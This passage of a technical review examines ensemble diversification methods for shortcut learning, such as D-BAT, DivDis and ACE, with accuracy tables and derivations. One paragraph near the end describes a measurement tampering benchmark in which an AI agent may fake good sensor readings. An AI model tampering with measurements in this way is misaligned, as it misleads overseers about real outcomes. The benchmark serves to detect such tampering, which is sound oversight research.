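Under every loss, real images moved more networks away from ethnicity than generated images did. The two sources were closer on the drawings. Between 1% and 16% of networks stopped relying on colour with real images, and between 4% and 11% with generated ones. Most of those networks turned to size, the next easiest feature. With generated images, at most 2 networks in 100 relied on shape, and under some losses none did. If shape had been the intended feature, someone would at best have had to find one of those two networks among the 100.

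The counts are also a poor measure of how well a network uses its new feature. Scimeca and colleagues tested each network on sets where only one feature predicted the label, and assigned the network to whichever feature gave the highest accuracy, however low that was. In an earlier workshop version of the work, *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023), the Kullback–Leibler loss moved 46% of networks away from ethnicity with generated images and 41% with real ones. Average accuracy on familiar faces fell to about 60% in both cases, when guessing would give 50%, so many of those networks had probably learned little about any feature.

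### Hard training examples

ImageNet has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and nobody has a list of its shortcuts or a matching set of images that break them. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, replaced the disagreement data with the training images that the ensemble finds hardest. Their method keeps D-BAT's penalty for agreement but multiplies it, for each training image $n$, by the weight

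$$\alpha_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\bar{\ell}^{\,2}},$$

where $\ell_n$ is the classification loss of the ensemble's averaged output on that image and $\bar{\ell}$ is the mean loss over the batch.

Within a batch, an image with twice the loss gets twice the weight. The average weight over the batch is $1/\bar{\ell}$, so the penalty becomes stronger as the ensemble improves. Early in training, when the mean loss might be 2, an image with twice the mean loss has a weight of 1. Once the mean has fallen to 0.5, such an image has a weight of 4. Rubinstein and colleagues wanted the penalty to start weak because an untrained ensemble's losses don't indicate which images are hard.

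Unlike D-BAT's disagreement data, these images have labels that the members are still learning, so the penalty works directly against the classification loss. The exact weights may not matter much for accuracy. A simpler version, which made members disagree only on about 18,000 low-confidence images chosen in advance, had nearly the same accuracy on every test set.

Comparing all the members is expensive: an ensemble of 50 has 1,225 pairs. The method therefore picks one random pair for each batch. The researchers also started from a large pretrained network and trained only its last two layers. They tested the ensembles on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because standard networks misclassify them:

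| Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) | 5 members | 50 members |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Members with different training settings | 39.9 | 42.5 |
| DivDis | 36.3 | not reported |
| D-BAT | 37.8 | not reported |
| Scalable Ensemble Diversification | 43.0 | 50.6 |

A single network scored 37.9%. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet's objects, the five-member ensemble scored 48.7%, compared with 46.5% for an ensemble whose members had different training settings. DivDis scored 41.8% there, below a single network's 44.7%, even though its disagreement data came from ImageNet-R itself. The new method lowered accuracy on familiar images only slightly with five members, and by between one and two points with 50.

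The random pairing seems to account for much of the gain. When Rubinstein and colleagues compared all pairs in an ensemble of five, one pass through the data took 585 seconds instead of 53, and accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 42.4% to 37.6%, no better than a single network. They also found that random selection sometimes created diversity without a disagreement penalty, possibly because members then learn from different batches. Running the method with random selection but no penalty would show how much the hard examples contribute.

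The best member was only about as good as the best in the other ensembles, so the improvement on ImageNet-A came from combining members. There is no sign that any one member had learned a much more reliable feature. The improvement also depended on the pretrained network. With a smaller network and only the last layer trained, accuracy was within 0.2 points of an ordinary ensemble's on all five test sets.

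Waterbirds gives clearer evidence for the hard examples themselves, because the researchers turned off random pairing there. They trained ensembles of four and measured worst-group accuracy:

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Best member | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.5 | 72.0 |
| D-BAT | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| DivDis | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| Scalable Ensemble Diversification | 83.5 | 80.6 |

D-BAT and DivDis trained their members to disagree on the balanced validation images, while the new method used only the training set and still produced the best ensemble. DivDis had the best single member, so it is the better choice for someone who can identify which member is best.

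The Waterbirds training set contains 240 minority images, and a network that relies on the background has high loss on exactly those images. The method can therefore find useful disagreement data without knowing the groups. Waterbirds-CC has no such images. A background classifier would have the highest loss on photographs with ambiguous backgrounds, such as a marsh, and members could disagree about those without learning anything about birds. The weights would make this worse by making the penalty strongest where it helps least. Because the background fits every label, the mean loss can fall close to zero, and at a mean loss of 0.01 the average weight would be 100.

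## When forced disagreement misses the intended feature

D-BAT and DivDis each found the intended feature in some experiments and missed it in others. To find out why, Benoit and colleagues ran the published code for both methods and varied the disagreement data, the network and the number of members. They assumed that someone could always pick the best member, so a low score means that training never produced a good one.

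### How often the shortcut is right in the disagreement data

The spurious ratio $r$ is the share of inputs on which the shortcut gives the right label. It is 1 in the Waterbirds-CC training set, 0.5 in the balanced validation set, and 0 in a set that contains only minority images. Benoit and colleagues analysed the effect of $r$ on a problem that the inventors of both methods had used, in which the inputs are points in a square. The training points fill two opposite quarters of the square, and every classifier is a straight line through the centre. The first classifier's line is horizontal and follows the shortcut, while the correct line is vertical.

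Their first proposition gives the second classifier's line. To compare the two losses fairly, they trained DivDis one member at a time, as D-BAT does, and called this version DivDis-Seq.

At a ratio of 0, the disagreement data come only from the other two quarters. D-BAT's line is then vertical, while DivDis-Seq's is diagonal because independence requires it to agree with the first classifier on half of the points. Pagliardini and colleagues had found this by experiment, and the proof confirms it.

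At a ratio of 0.5, the disagreement data cover all four quarters evenly, and DivDis-Seq's independence objective leads it to the correct rule. D-BAT still trains its second classifier to contradict the first everywhere, including in the two quarters where the first is right. The second classifier therefore learns the exact opposite of the shortcut rule and misclassifies every training point.

Between these two ratios, DivDis-Seq's line turns gradually towards the vertical. If $\theta$ is the angle that remains between them, the proof gives

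$$\tan\theta = \frac{1-2r}{1-r}.$$

The points between the two lines are the ones that DivDis-Seq gets wrong. If minority points are spread evenly over their two quarters, the share misclassified is half of $\tan\theta$:

| Spurious ratio of the disagreement data | Angle from the correct line | Minority points misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45° | 50% |
| 0.1 | 42° | 44% |
| 0.25 | 34° | 33% |
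| 0.4 | 18° | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0° | 0% |

The result for D-BAT depends on an assumption that every predicted probability is exactly 0 or 1, which makes the penalty for a single agreement infinite. With ordinary probabilities, the penalty's weight $\alpha$ matters. Suppose the first network is certain of its answers, and the second cannot tell training images from disagreement images that show the same familiar combination. On such images it minimises $-\log p - \alpha r\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability for the true label, and the minimum is at

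$$p = \frac{1}{1+\alpha r}.$$

The second network keeps the right answer as long as $\alpha r$ is below 1. Benoit and colleagues used $\alpha = 5$ in their main image experiments. At $r = 0.5$, $p$ is then 0.29, so the penalty overrides the labels. With $\alpha = 1$, $p$ would be 0.67.

In practice, a smaller $\alpha$ did not fix D-BAT, although the above suggests it would. On MNIST-CIFAR, larger values generally gave better accuracy, and choosing the best $\alpha$ for each ratio did not change the pattern. A weak penalty probably cannot move a network from the digit to the photograph, which is much harder to learn.

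The MNIST-CIFAR results matched the proposition. D-BAT did best at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower at other ratios. Both methods' accuracy approached chance as the ratio neared 1, because the disagreement data then looked like the training data. Pagliardini and colleagues paired digits and photographs at random in their test, which gives a ratio of 0.5, so their result of 73.3% may understate what D-BAT can do on this dataset.

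The effect was much smaller on a version of CelebA-CC with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut. D-BAT's accuracy was 84.6% at a ratio of 0 and 82.8% at 0.5, while DivDis-Seq's was 84.8% and 86.1%. At a ratio of 1, D-BAT scored 74.6% and DivDis-Seq 73.2%. These are average accuracies, and accuracy on the worst group may have changed more.

A ratio of 0.5 suits DivDis only when at least one of the two features is evenly split. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, worked out the general condition. If a share $a$ of the inputs has one label, and a share $b$ has the shortcut value that goes with that label in training, the two features can be independent only at a ratio of

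$$r = ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

In one version of CelebA-CC, 92% of the people in the unlabelled photographs have dark hair and 20% are men, so the features are independent when the ratio is 0.25. An engineer who does not know the shortcut cannot measure the ratio, so they cannot tell which of the two losses suits the data.

### Diverse models that are all at chance

The square allows only straight lines, which leaves few ways to disagree. A deep network can label new images in almost any pattern. Take one new photograph from each Waterbirds group, in the order landbird on land, landbird on water, waterbird on land, waterbird on water. The true labels are LLWW, with L for "landbird" and W for "waterbird". Now consider seven other models:

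| Model's labels | Correct out of 4 |
|---|---|
| LWLW (follows the background) | 2 |
| LWWL | 2 |
| LLLL | 2 |
| WWWW | 2 |
| WLWL | 2 |
| WLLW | 2 |
| WWLL | 0 |

Any two of these models agree on at most half of the photographs, which is as much diversity as either method could require, but none of the models does better than guessing.

The second proposition of Benoit and colleagues extends this to any number of photographs $N$ for which a suitable code exists, such as any power of two. The Hadamard code, an error-correcting code, contains $2N$ patterns of length $N$, and any two of them differ in at least half of their positions. Flipping the same positions in every pattern preserves these differences, so we can flip whichever positions turn one pattern into the true labels. The other $2N-1$ patterns then differ from the true labels in at least half of their positions. For 1,024 photographs,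 this gives 2,047 models that differ from each other as required and whose accuracy is at or below chance.

This is a worst case, but a random collection would do little better. If 2,047 models labelled 1,024 photographs by coin flips, the best would typically score about 55%. Diversity therefore helps only if the network's bias rules out nearly all of these patterns and keeps the intended one.

Networks do rule out most of them. Benoit and colleagues tested this by labelling images with a diversified model's predictions, training two new networks on those labels, and measuring how often the new networks agreed on further images. Agreement should be high if the predictions follow a pattern that is easy for networks to learn. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, it was 0.63 when the extra labels were random, 0.83 when they were the true labels, and 0.82 and 0.81 when they came from models trained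 with D-BAT and DivDis. But those two models scored only 60.1% and 57.3% on a test where guessing gives 50%. The penalties had moved the networks to easily learned patterns, but mostly not to the intended one.

Pretraining changed which patterns D-BAT and DivDis found. On Waterbirds, D-BAT reached a worst-group accuracy of 25.3% with randomly initialized networks and 59.1% with networks pretrained on ImageNet. DivDis reached 28.9% and 81.3%. Agreement between new networks was high in every case, between 0.86 and 0.91, so an engineer cannot use it to determine whether a model has learned to recognize the bird.

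### The choice of network

Benoit and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC for six of them. ResNet-50 is a standard convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches. MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO are methods for pretraining on unlabeled images.

| Network | Ordinary training (%) | D-BAT, second member (%) | DivDis, better head (%) |
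|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained with labels | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained with labels | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 |
| ViT-B/16, MAE | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 |
| ViT-B/16, DINO | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 |

The best network beat the second best by 10.5 points with D-BAT and 21.1 points with DivDis. Scores under ordinary training poorly predicted these gaps. The ResNet-50 and the ViT-B/16 pretrained with labels scored within 3 points of each other under ordinary training, but with DivDis one scored 70.5% and the other 22.7%.

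DivDis's best score is still below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported for the same kind of network. To treat both methods alike, Benoit and colleagues turned off DivDis's usual random alterations of the training images and used a different version of Waterbirds. Either change could explain the difference.

The gaps on Office-Home, the dataset of everyday objects, are similar in size but weaker evidence. The pretrained ViT-B/16 beat the next network by 17.3 points with D-BAT and 14.8 with DivDis, but it also led by 14.7 points with ordinary training, so most of its advantage did not come from training for disagreement.

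ImageNet accuracy also did not predict which network would perform best. The ViT-B/16 pretrained with MAE had the highest ImageNet accuracy of the group, but it did not come first with either method on either dataset.

### The same data can suit one network and defeat another

Different networks may prefer different shortcuts, and each shortcut has its own spurious ratio in the same disagreement data. Benoit and colleagues designed an experiment to show how much this can matter, in which networks sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into two groups of five classes. From earlier work, they took two artificial ways of labelling the photographs. One was especially easy to learn for a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network without convolutions, and the other for a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network.

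They kept about 12,000 training photographs on which both artificial labellings matched the true labels, which made both of them completely correlated shortcuts. They then prepared two sets of disagreement data. In one, the MLP's preferred shortcut was always wrong and the ResNet's was right half of the time. In the other, these roles were reversed. D-BAT's second member scored as follows on held-out photographs from the same source as the disagreement data:

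| Disagreement data | MLP (%) | ResNet-18 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP's shortcut at ratio 0, ResNet's at 0.5 | 89.2 | 56.7 |
| MLP's shortcut at ratio 0.5, ResNet's at 0 | 55.4 | 77.0 |

Each network performed well when its shortcut was reversed and close to chance when its shortcut was uninformative, as the first proposition predicts for D-BAT. As the researchers moved gradually from one set of disagreement data to the other, one network's accuracy fell steadily while the other's rose. A ViT and a ResNet-18 behaved similarly, though the contrast was smaller for the ViT, which scored 76.4% in its favourable setting and 68.1% in the other.

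The researchers chose the data to produce this reversal, so the result shows that a reversal can happen but not how often. They also tested this only with D-BAT. Still, an engineer who replaces a network with a newer one may also need different disagreement data, even if the task is otherwise unchanged.

### Training more members

If two members miss the intended feature, a third or fourth might find it. Benoit and colleagues tested this by taking the second-best network for each method and dataset and training up to five members:

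| Best member's accuracy (%) | 2 members | 3 members | 4 members | 5 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT, Waterbirds-CC (worst group) | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| DivDis, Waterbirds-CC (worst group) | 49.4 | 51.7 | 49.6 | 48.4 |
| D-BAT, Office-Home | 61.9 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| DivDis, Office-Home | 55.9 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 53.1 |

The extra members made almost no difference. On Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT's third, fourth and fifth members scored about 45%, well below the second member. This is consistent with D-BAT's penalty, which pushes a third member towards giving both classes equal probability wherever the first two disagree.

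DivDis performed worse with many heads. Preliminary tests suggested that training no longer reduced the diversity loss properly beyond about eight heads, because the loss averages over every pair. Penalising the worst pair might work better. The result therefore applies to these two losses, not to large collections in general. Teney and colleagues' gradient penalty worked better with 32 networks than with 8, although their networks were tiny and their images were collages.

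### The accuracy cost of diversity

A broader objection is that forcing good models to differ makes them worse. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained nearly 600 ensembles with four methods that can either encourage or discourage diversity. They split an ensemble's loss into two parts:

$$\text{ensemble loss} = \text{average member loss} - \text{diversity}.$$

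Diversity here means how much averaging the members' predictions improves on the typical member. Increasing it lowers the ensemble's loss only if the members' own losses rise by less than diversity does. Encouraging diversity helped ensembles of small networks, such as an 8-layer ResNet, but consistently hurt ensembles of larger ones, such as an 18-layer ResNet. Discouraging diversity did not harm the ensembles of larger networks.

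Abe and colleagues attribute this to confident, correct predictions, which make up most of a large network's output. Suppose two members each give the right label a probability of 0.99, so the ensemble's loss is 0.010. If a penalty pushes one of them down to 0.80, diversity rises by 0.006 but the average member loss rises by 0.107, so the ensemble's loss increases to 0.111. The other member's probability cannot rise enough to compensate because 0.99 is already close to the maximum. If both members instead start at 0.5, they can move to 0.9 and 0.1 without changing their average probability, so disagreement on an uncertain input can leave the ensemble's loss unchanged.

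They also built more than 1,000 ensembles from a pool of 304 existing networks with different architectures. Mixing architectures brought slight gains and did not make the individual members worse. Using stronger members brought much larger gains, even though stronger members tended to be less diverse.

These results do not directly apply to D-BAT and DivDis. Abe and colleagues averaged their diversity terms over the training data, where members should agree because they are learning the same labels. D-BAT and DivDis instead train members to fit those labels and to differ on other inputs. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that diversity may help when extra training data are available. They also measured ordinary performance across all inputs, whereas an ensemble for a shortcut problem can be useful despite slightly lower average performance if one member classifies the minority images correctly.

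But the same harm can recur with any disagreement images that the first member already classifies correctly, though D-BAT's small penalty weights limit it. In Benoit and colleagues' Office-Home results, D-BAT's second member matched ordinary training to within a point, or beat it, with all ten networks. DivDis's better head did worse than ordinary training with seven of the ten, and was 5.2 points worse with the strongest network.

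### Disagreement on selected inputs

Benoit and colleagues suggest mixing the two losses in proportions that depend on an estimate of the spurious ratio, collecting disagreement data with a suitable ratio, or giving each member a different architecture and pretraining. The first two require knowledge of the ratio. ACE, the method of Daniels and colleagues, requires only a lower bound on $1-r$, the share of unlabelled inputs where the two features conflict.

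ACE trains two heads on a shared network, like DivDis. Both heads learn the training labels. For each batch of unlabelled images, the algorithm then does the following:

1. It multiplies the probability that the first head gives to label 0 by the probability that the second gives to label 1. The product is high if the heads already lean towards disagreeing in that direction.
2. It selects the images with the highest products and trains the first head to answer 0 on them and the second to answer 1.
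3. It repeats both steps with the labels exchanged.
4. It leaves the remaining images alone.

With a batch of 64 images, the algorithm selects three images for each direction when the lower bound is 0.1 and sixteen when it is 0.5. In most experiments, the bound starts at zero and rises during training, so the heads first disagree on the clearest cases. For datasets where one kind of conflict is much more common, such as CelebA-CC, the algorithm ranks both directions together instead of selecting equal numbers.

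Selecting images removes the conflict between the penalty and the correct answer. Suppose one head recognises birds perfectly and the other recognises backgrounds perfectly. They disagree with full confidence on every minority image and on no others. If each direction has at least as many minority images as the algorithm selects, the heads should disagree on every selected image, and the penalty is zero. Daniels and colleagues proved this. They also proved that the same pair of heads reaches the lowest possible D-BAT penalty only when the spurious ratio is 0, and the lowest possible independence term only when the features are independent.

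A good loss should meet this condition, but meeting it doesn't guarantee success. Other pairs of heads can also reach zero, and the ordinary training loss meets the condition trivially. The proof also doesn't cover training in batches. If minority images make up exactly half of the data and the bound is 0.5, nearly half of all batches of 64 will contain fewer than sixteen images of a given kind, and ACE will force some wrong disagreements. A bound somewhat below the true share is therefore safer.

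Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets with complete correlation, at spurious ratios from 0.9 down to 0. They averaged accuracy on the intended feature and the shortcut, since a good pair of heads should capture both. ACE with a bound of 0.1 did best when 10% of the unlabelled inputs were minority examples. ACE with a bound of 0.5 did best when at least half were, but did poorly when the share fell below the bound. DivDis peaked at a ratio of 0.5 and D-BAT at 0, as Benoit and colleagues had found. ACE therefore makes forced disagreement work on a wider range of data, but the user still has to know roughly what share of the unlabelled inputs are minority examples.

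They also tested the standard version of Waterbirds, which has some minority images in its training set:

| Method | Bird, average accuracy (%) | Background, average accuracy (%) | Bird, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

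ACE separated the background from the bird much better than DivDis did. Its lead in worst-group accuracy is less certain, because DivDis's figure had a standard deviation of 8.1 points. D-BAT's low score is weak evidence of how well the method can perform, because Daniels and colleagues gave its penalty a weight of 0.15 in this test, 1,500 times the value that Pagliardini and colleagues had found best on Waterbirds. Daniels and colleagues chose the weights without labels from the new setting, as an engineer may have to, and D-BAT has no good way to choose its weight under that restriction.

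ACE includes a way to choose its bound without labels. The penalty on held-out unlabelled data should stay about the same as the bound rises, then get worse once the bound exceeds the true share of minority inputs. The signal was strong on constructed images and moderate on photographs. But the researchers chose the cut-off for "worse" using the true shares and test results, so nobody has yet shown that the method works on a new dataset.

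In one application, the direction of the disagreement also identified the right head. In the measurement tampering benchmark, a model must tell whether an AI agent achieved a good outcome or interfered with the sensors that report it. In the trusted training examples, good readings always mean good outcomes. In the new setting, an agent may fake good readings but never bad ones, so the heads should disagree in only one direction. The right head is the one that answers "bad outcome" when they disagree. On a task about guarding a diamond, ACE came within a point of the best existing method at ranking real successes above fake ones. On a task with generated stories, it beat DivDis and two simple baselines but not the best method, which also used patterns of conflict between several sensors.

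Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that ACE's heads can still fit the training labels while disagreeing based on an unrelated feature. Selecting inputs controls how often the heads disagree but not what they disagree about.

### Work in 2026

Recent methods also limit where or how members differ, but none removes this problem. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) blurs a random 30% of the training images and trains several heads to classify the clear ones correctly and disagree on the blurred ones. This protects accuracy on clear images, where the heads have no reason to differ. It seems less useful against shortcuts, because a blurred duck on a pond still has its usual background. The heads can satisfy the rule by detecting blur, and they may still all follow the background in a sharp photograph of a duck on land.

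Rubinstein and colleagues chose hard training images instead, which avoids forcing disagreement on confident, correct predictions, where it would do more harm. But *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that simply restricting to difficult examples either produced the same solutions as an ordinary ensemble or ran into spurious correlations.

*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem in networks that adjust to unlabelled images during use. A common method changes a few of the network's weights to make its predictions more confident. Five runs on blurred photographs ended with almost identical confidence, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, so making the network more confident did not determine how accurate it became.

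They therefore adapted several copies of those weights at once and averaged the copies' predictions. They tried penalizing similar outputs, similar weights and similar input gradients. The gradient penalty, which resembles Teney and colleagues', worked best. When images arrived one at a time, the whole method gained 2 to 3 points over earlier ones. With a vision transformer, using several copies without a diversity penalty gained 2.2 points, so the penalty probably contributed little in that setting.

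## How much uncertainty on minority errors is recovered

Training members to disagree can produce a member that uses the intended feature. Someone can then pick out that member and use it alone, but this doesn't improve the ensemble's uncertainty estimate. The training can also make members disagree on the inputs that a shortcut model gets wrong, which does improve the estimate and lets a person check those inputs without knowing which member to trust.

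Most of the published results for D-BAT, DivDis and ACE give the accuracy of the best member or of the average, but not how often the members disagreed on minority images, or how often they disagreed needlessly. Accuracy and disagreement can vary separately. If both heads learned to recognise the bird, accuracy would be high and disagreement would be low. If the second head were a poor bird classifier, the heads would disagree on most minority images but also on many others.

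### Asking for help whenever two heads differ

Suppose a two-headed classifier labels 1,000 bird photographs, 50 of them minority images, and sends every photograph on which its heads disagree to a person for review. The first head always goes by the background, so it gets all 950 majority images right and all 50 minority images wrong. The second head relies on the bird and is 95% accurate in every group.

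The heads differ on minority images when the second head is right and on majority images when it is wrong, each of which happens 47.5 times on average. The classifier therefore flags about 95 photographs and catches 95% of the first head's errors, but half of the flags are needless. If the second head is only 80% accurate, the classifier flags about 40 minority and 190 majority images. It then catches 80% of the errors, and only 17% of the 230 flags are useful.

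In general, if a share $m$ of the images are minority images and the second head has accuracy $a$ in every group, the useful share of requests is

$$\frac{ma}{ma + (1-m)(1-a)}.$$

It passes one half only when $a$ exceeds $1-m$, so the rarer the minority images are, the more accurate the second head has to be. The table includes some other second heads:

| Second head | Requests per 1,000 | First head's errors caught | Useful requests |
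|---|---|---|---|
| 99% accurate in every group | 59 | 99% | 84% |
| 95% accurate in every group | 95 | 95% | 50% |
| 80% accurate in every group | 230 | 80% | 17% |
| Guesses at random | 500 | 50% | 5% |
| Always contradicts the first head | 1,000 | 100% | 5% |
| 20% accurate on minority images, 99% on majority images | 19.5 | 20% | 51% |

The last row resembles an ordinary ensemble in which both members mostly follow the background. Its requests are as useful as those in the second row, but it misses four fifths of the errors. A study would have to report both columns to distinguish the two cases.

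Test sets can also make the method look more useful than it is. Half of the images in the Waterbirds test set are minority images, so a second head with 80% accuracy would make 80% of requests useful there. If minority images were as rare as in the example, only 17% of requests would be useful with the same head.

"Needless" here means that the first head was already right. With two labels, exactly one head is wrong whenever they differ, so each needless request would have prevented an error if the second head had been giving the answers. At 95% accuracy, either head alone makes 50 errors per 1,000 photographs. If the person always answers correctly, asking about the 95 photographs on which the heads differ leaves only the 2.5 minority images that both heads get wrong. The extra requests are made because it isn't known which head to trust, but someone who could choose the better head would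 still be left with its 50 errors.

### Evidence on minority errors themselves

Few studies report disagreement on minority errors directly. Wimmer and colleagues measured mutual information in ensembles trained with a colour shortcut, but their test images lacked the colour instead of having a misleading one.

*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) scored images by how much an ensemble's predictions conflicted, then examined the mistakes at each level of conflict. It attributes high-conflict mistakes to weaker correlations, and low-conflict mistakes to spurious correlations or wrong labels. For example, the networks classified some planes photographed against the sea as ships. Shared shortcut errors should show little conflict, as these mistakes do, but the interpretation rests on inspecting natural photographs, where nobody controlled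 the shortcut. Wrong labels also complicate it, since many images labeled "truck" that the networks confidently misclassified showed cars.

Published accuracies sometimes imply a minimum rate of disagreement. In the Waterbirds test by Daniels and colleagues, one of ACE's heads identified the bird in 92.8% of images and the other identified the background in 90.7%. If these are plain averages over the balanced test set, both heads were right about their own feature in at least 83.5% of images. Majority images make up half the set, so minority images where both heads were right make up at least 33.5% of it. Two such heads must disagree on a minority image, so they disagreed on at least 67% of the minority images.

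The same calculation gives a minimum of 28% for DivDis and zero for D-BAT and ordinary training. The true rates could be much higher in all four cases, and the calculation does not measure how many majority images the heads disagreed on. Still, it suggests that ACE recovered substantial useful disagreement on a dataset where ordinary members often share their errors.

### Tests on unfamiliar inputs

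The D-BAT paper has two experiments on uncertainty, both using inputs that belong to none of the training classes. In the first, Pagliardini and colleagues trained pairs of networks to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, with the digits 2 to 9 as disagreement data. They then made artificial images by blending a zero and a one in proportions set by a number $t$:

$$t \cdot (\text{image of a one}) + (1-t)\cdot(\text{image of a zero}), \qquad -1 \le t \le 2.$$

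At $t = 0$ and $t = 1$ the image is a real digit, and a good ensemble should be confident. It should be uncertain everywhere else, including below 0 and above 1, where the formula exaggerates one digit and subtracts the other. Ordinary ensembles were uncertain only around the point where their answer changed from zero to one. D-BAT's ensembles were also uncertain far from that point. Both kinds of ensemble were about 99% accurate on real digits.

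The second experiment trained ensembles of four models on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. D-BAT used the other five classes as disagreement data. The ensembles then classified photographs from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Ordinary ensembles often gave their top label a probability above 0.9, as did Monte Carlo dropout, while D-BAT's ensembles mostly gave theirs less than 0.7. On the familiar classes, D-BAT's ensembles had an accuracy of 91.2%, compared with 92% for ordinary ensembles.

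If three of the four members had confidently predicted the same class, the average probability for that class would have been about 0.75 or more. Values below 0.7 therefore mean that at least two members disagreed with the others or that some members had low confidence. Low confidence is plausible because D-BAT's penalty pushes later members towards a probability of 0.5 wherever earlier ones disagree. Both experiments report the uncertainty of the averaged prediction, which does not distinguish disagreement between members from low confidence in individual members.

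These results show that D-BAT improves the detection of unfamiliar images, but not that it would flag a duck on land. The training encouraged disagreement on photographs of unfamiliar things, and the test used more such photographs. A minority image contains a familiar bird and a familiar background in an unusual combination, so a member that had learned only to detect unfamiliar objects would pass the CIFAR test but fail to flag the duck.

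Rubinstein and colleagues ran similar tests on a larger scale with Scalable Ensemble Diversification, which makes members disagree on hard training images. They counted how many different labels five members predicted for each image. For an ordinary ensemble, the average was 1.05 on ImageNet photographs and 1.09 on slightly corrupted ones, so its members nearly always agreed.

The method greatly raised these counts. In the version that best detected corruptions such as blur and fog, the average count was 5.00 on both corrupted and ordinary images. All five members gave different answers to practically every photograph, so asking for help whenever they differ would mean asking almost every time. At most one of five different answers can be right, so the members' average accuracy cannot have been much above 20%. The ensemble's accuracy was 1.0%.

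This ensemble could still detect corrupted images because the researchers used a graded score. For each label, they took the highest probability that any member gave it, then added these up over all labels. They also divided by the number of labels, which does not affect the ranking. Without that division, the score for five members ranges from 1, when their predictions are identical, to 5, when each is certain of a different label. The average was 3.98 on ordinary images, 4.16 on slightly corrupted ones and 4.46 on heavily corrupted ones. Only the differences between these scores are informative, so anyone using the ensemble would first need ordinary images for comparison.

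The version tuned to detect unfamiliar objects was much more usable. Its members gave 1.36 different labels on average for ordinary photographs, 4.68 for photographs of plants from iNaturalist and 4.11 for a collection of unfamiliar objects from OpenImages. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 82.9%, compared with 85.4% for a single network. The table gives the chance that each method scores a random unfamiliar or corrupted image as more uncertain than a random ordinary one, where 0.5 is guessing:

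| Method and score | Slight corruption | Heavy corruption | iNaturalist | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, confidence | 0.615 | 0.833 | 0.958 | 0.909 |
| Members with different training settings, average confidence | 0.642 | 0.861 | 0.969 | 0.923 |
| D-BAT's penalty, graded disagreement | 0.599 | 0.850 | 0.971 | 0.939 |
| Scalable Ensemble Diversification, graded disagreement | 0.681 | 0.894 | 0.977 | 0.941 |

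The new method detected unfamiliar objects only slightly better than D-BAT's penalty did. Its lead on corrupted images was larger, but this came from the version with 1.0% accuracy, so that version would need a separate classifier beside it. Rubinstein and colleagues also chose each version by how well it detected these same kinds of image, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic.

In a collection of drawings and other renditions, many of the images that ensemble members disagreed about most were ambiguous. One had the official label "cowboy hat", but "comic book" would also have been reasonable. A person reviewing such an image would learn little about shortcuts.

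More recent work has the same gap. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* trains heads to disagree on blurred satellite images and tests them on other collections of satellite and aerial images, but the tests did not include groups with a misleading shortcut. On two of these collections, fifteen heads on three networks matched or beat an ensemble of five full networks while using about 38% fewer weights.

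### Using disagreement to find minority examples

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) provide the most direct evidence that disagreement can point to minority examples, in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*. They compared a fully trained network with a regularised version of itself, meaning one that had less opportunity to fit the training data closely. The regularised version was either a checkpoint saved earlier in the same training run or the final network with random units in the last layer switched off. They ranked unlabelled held-out examples by how much the two predictions differed, asked for labels for the top few, and used these labelled examples to adjust the network's last layer.

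Because they knew every example's group, they could check what the ranking had found. Two of their datasets are text. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments and the shortcut is any mention of an identity, such as a religion. MultiNLI is the full version of the sentence-pair dataset from which Lee and colleagues made MultiNLI-CC. The table gives the share of selected examples that came from the worst-performing groups:

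| Selected by | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection (whole held-out set) | 50% | 1% | 7% | 2% |
| Disagreement with an earlier checkpoint | 67% | 2% | 24% | 4% |
| Disagreement with units switched off | 55% | 13% | 13% | 3% |
| Highest loss, which requires labels | 45% | 25% | 51% | 4% |

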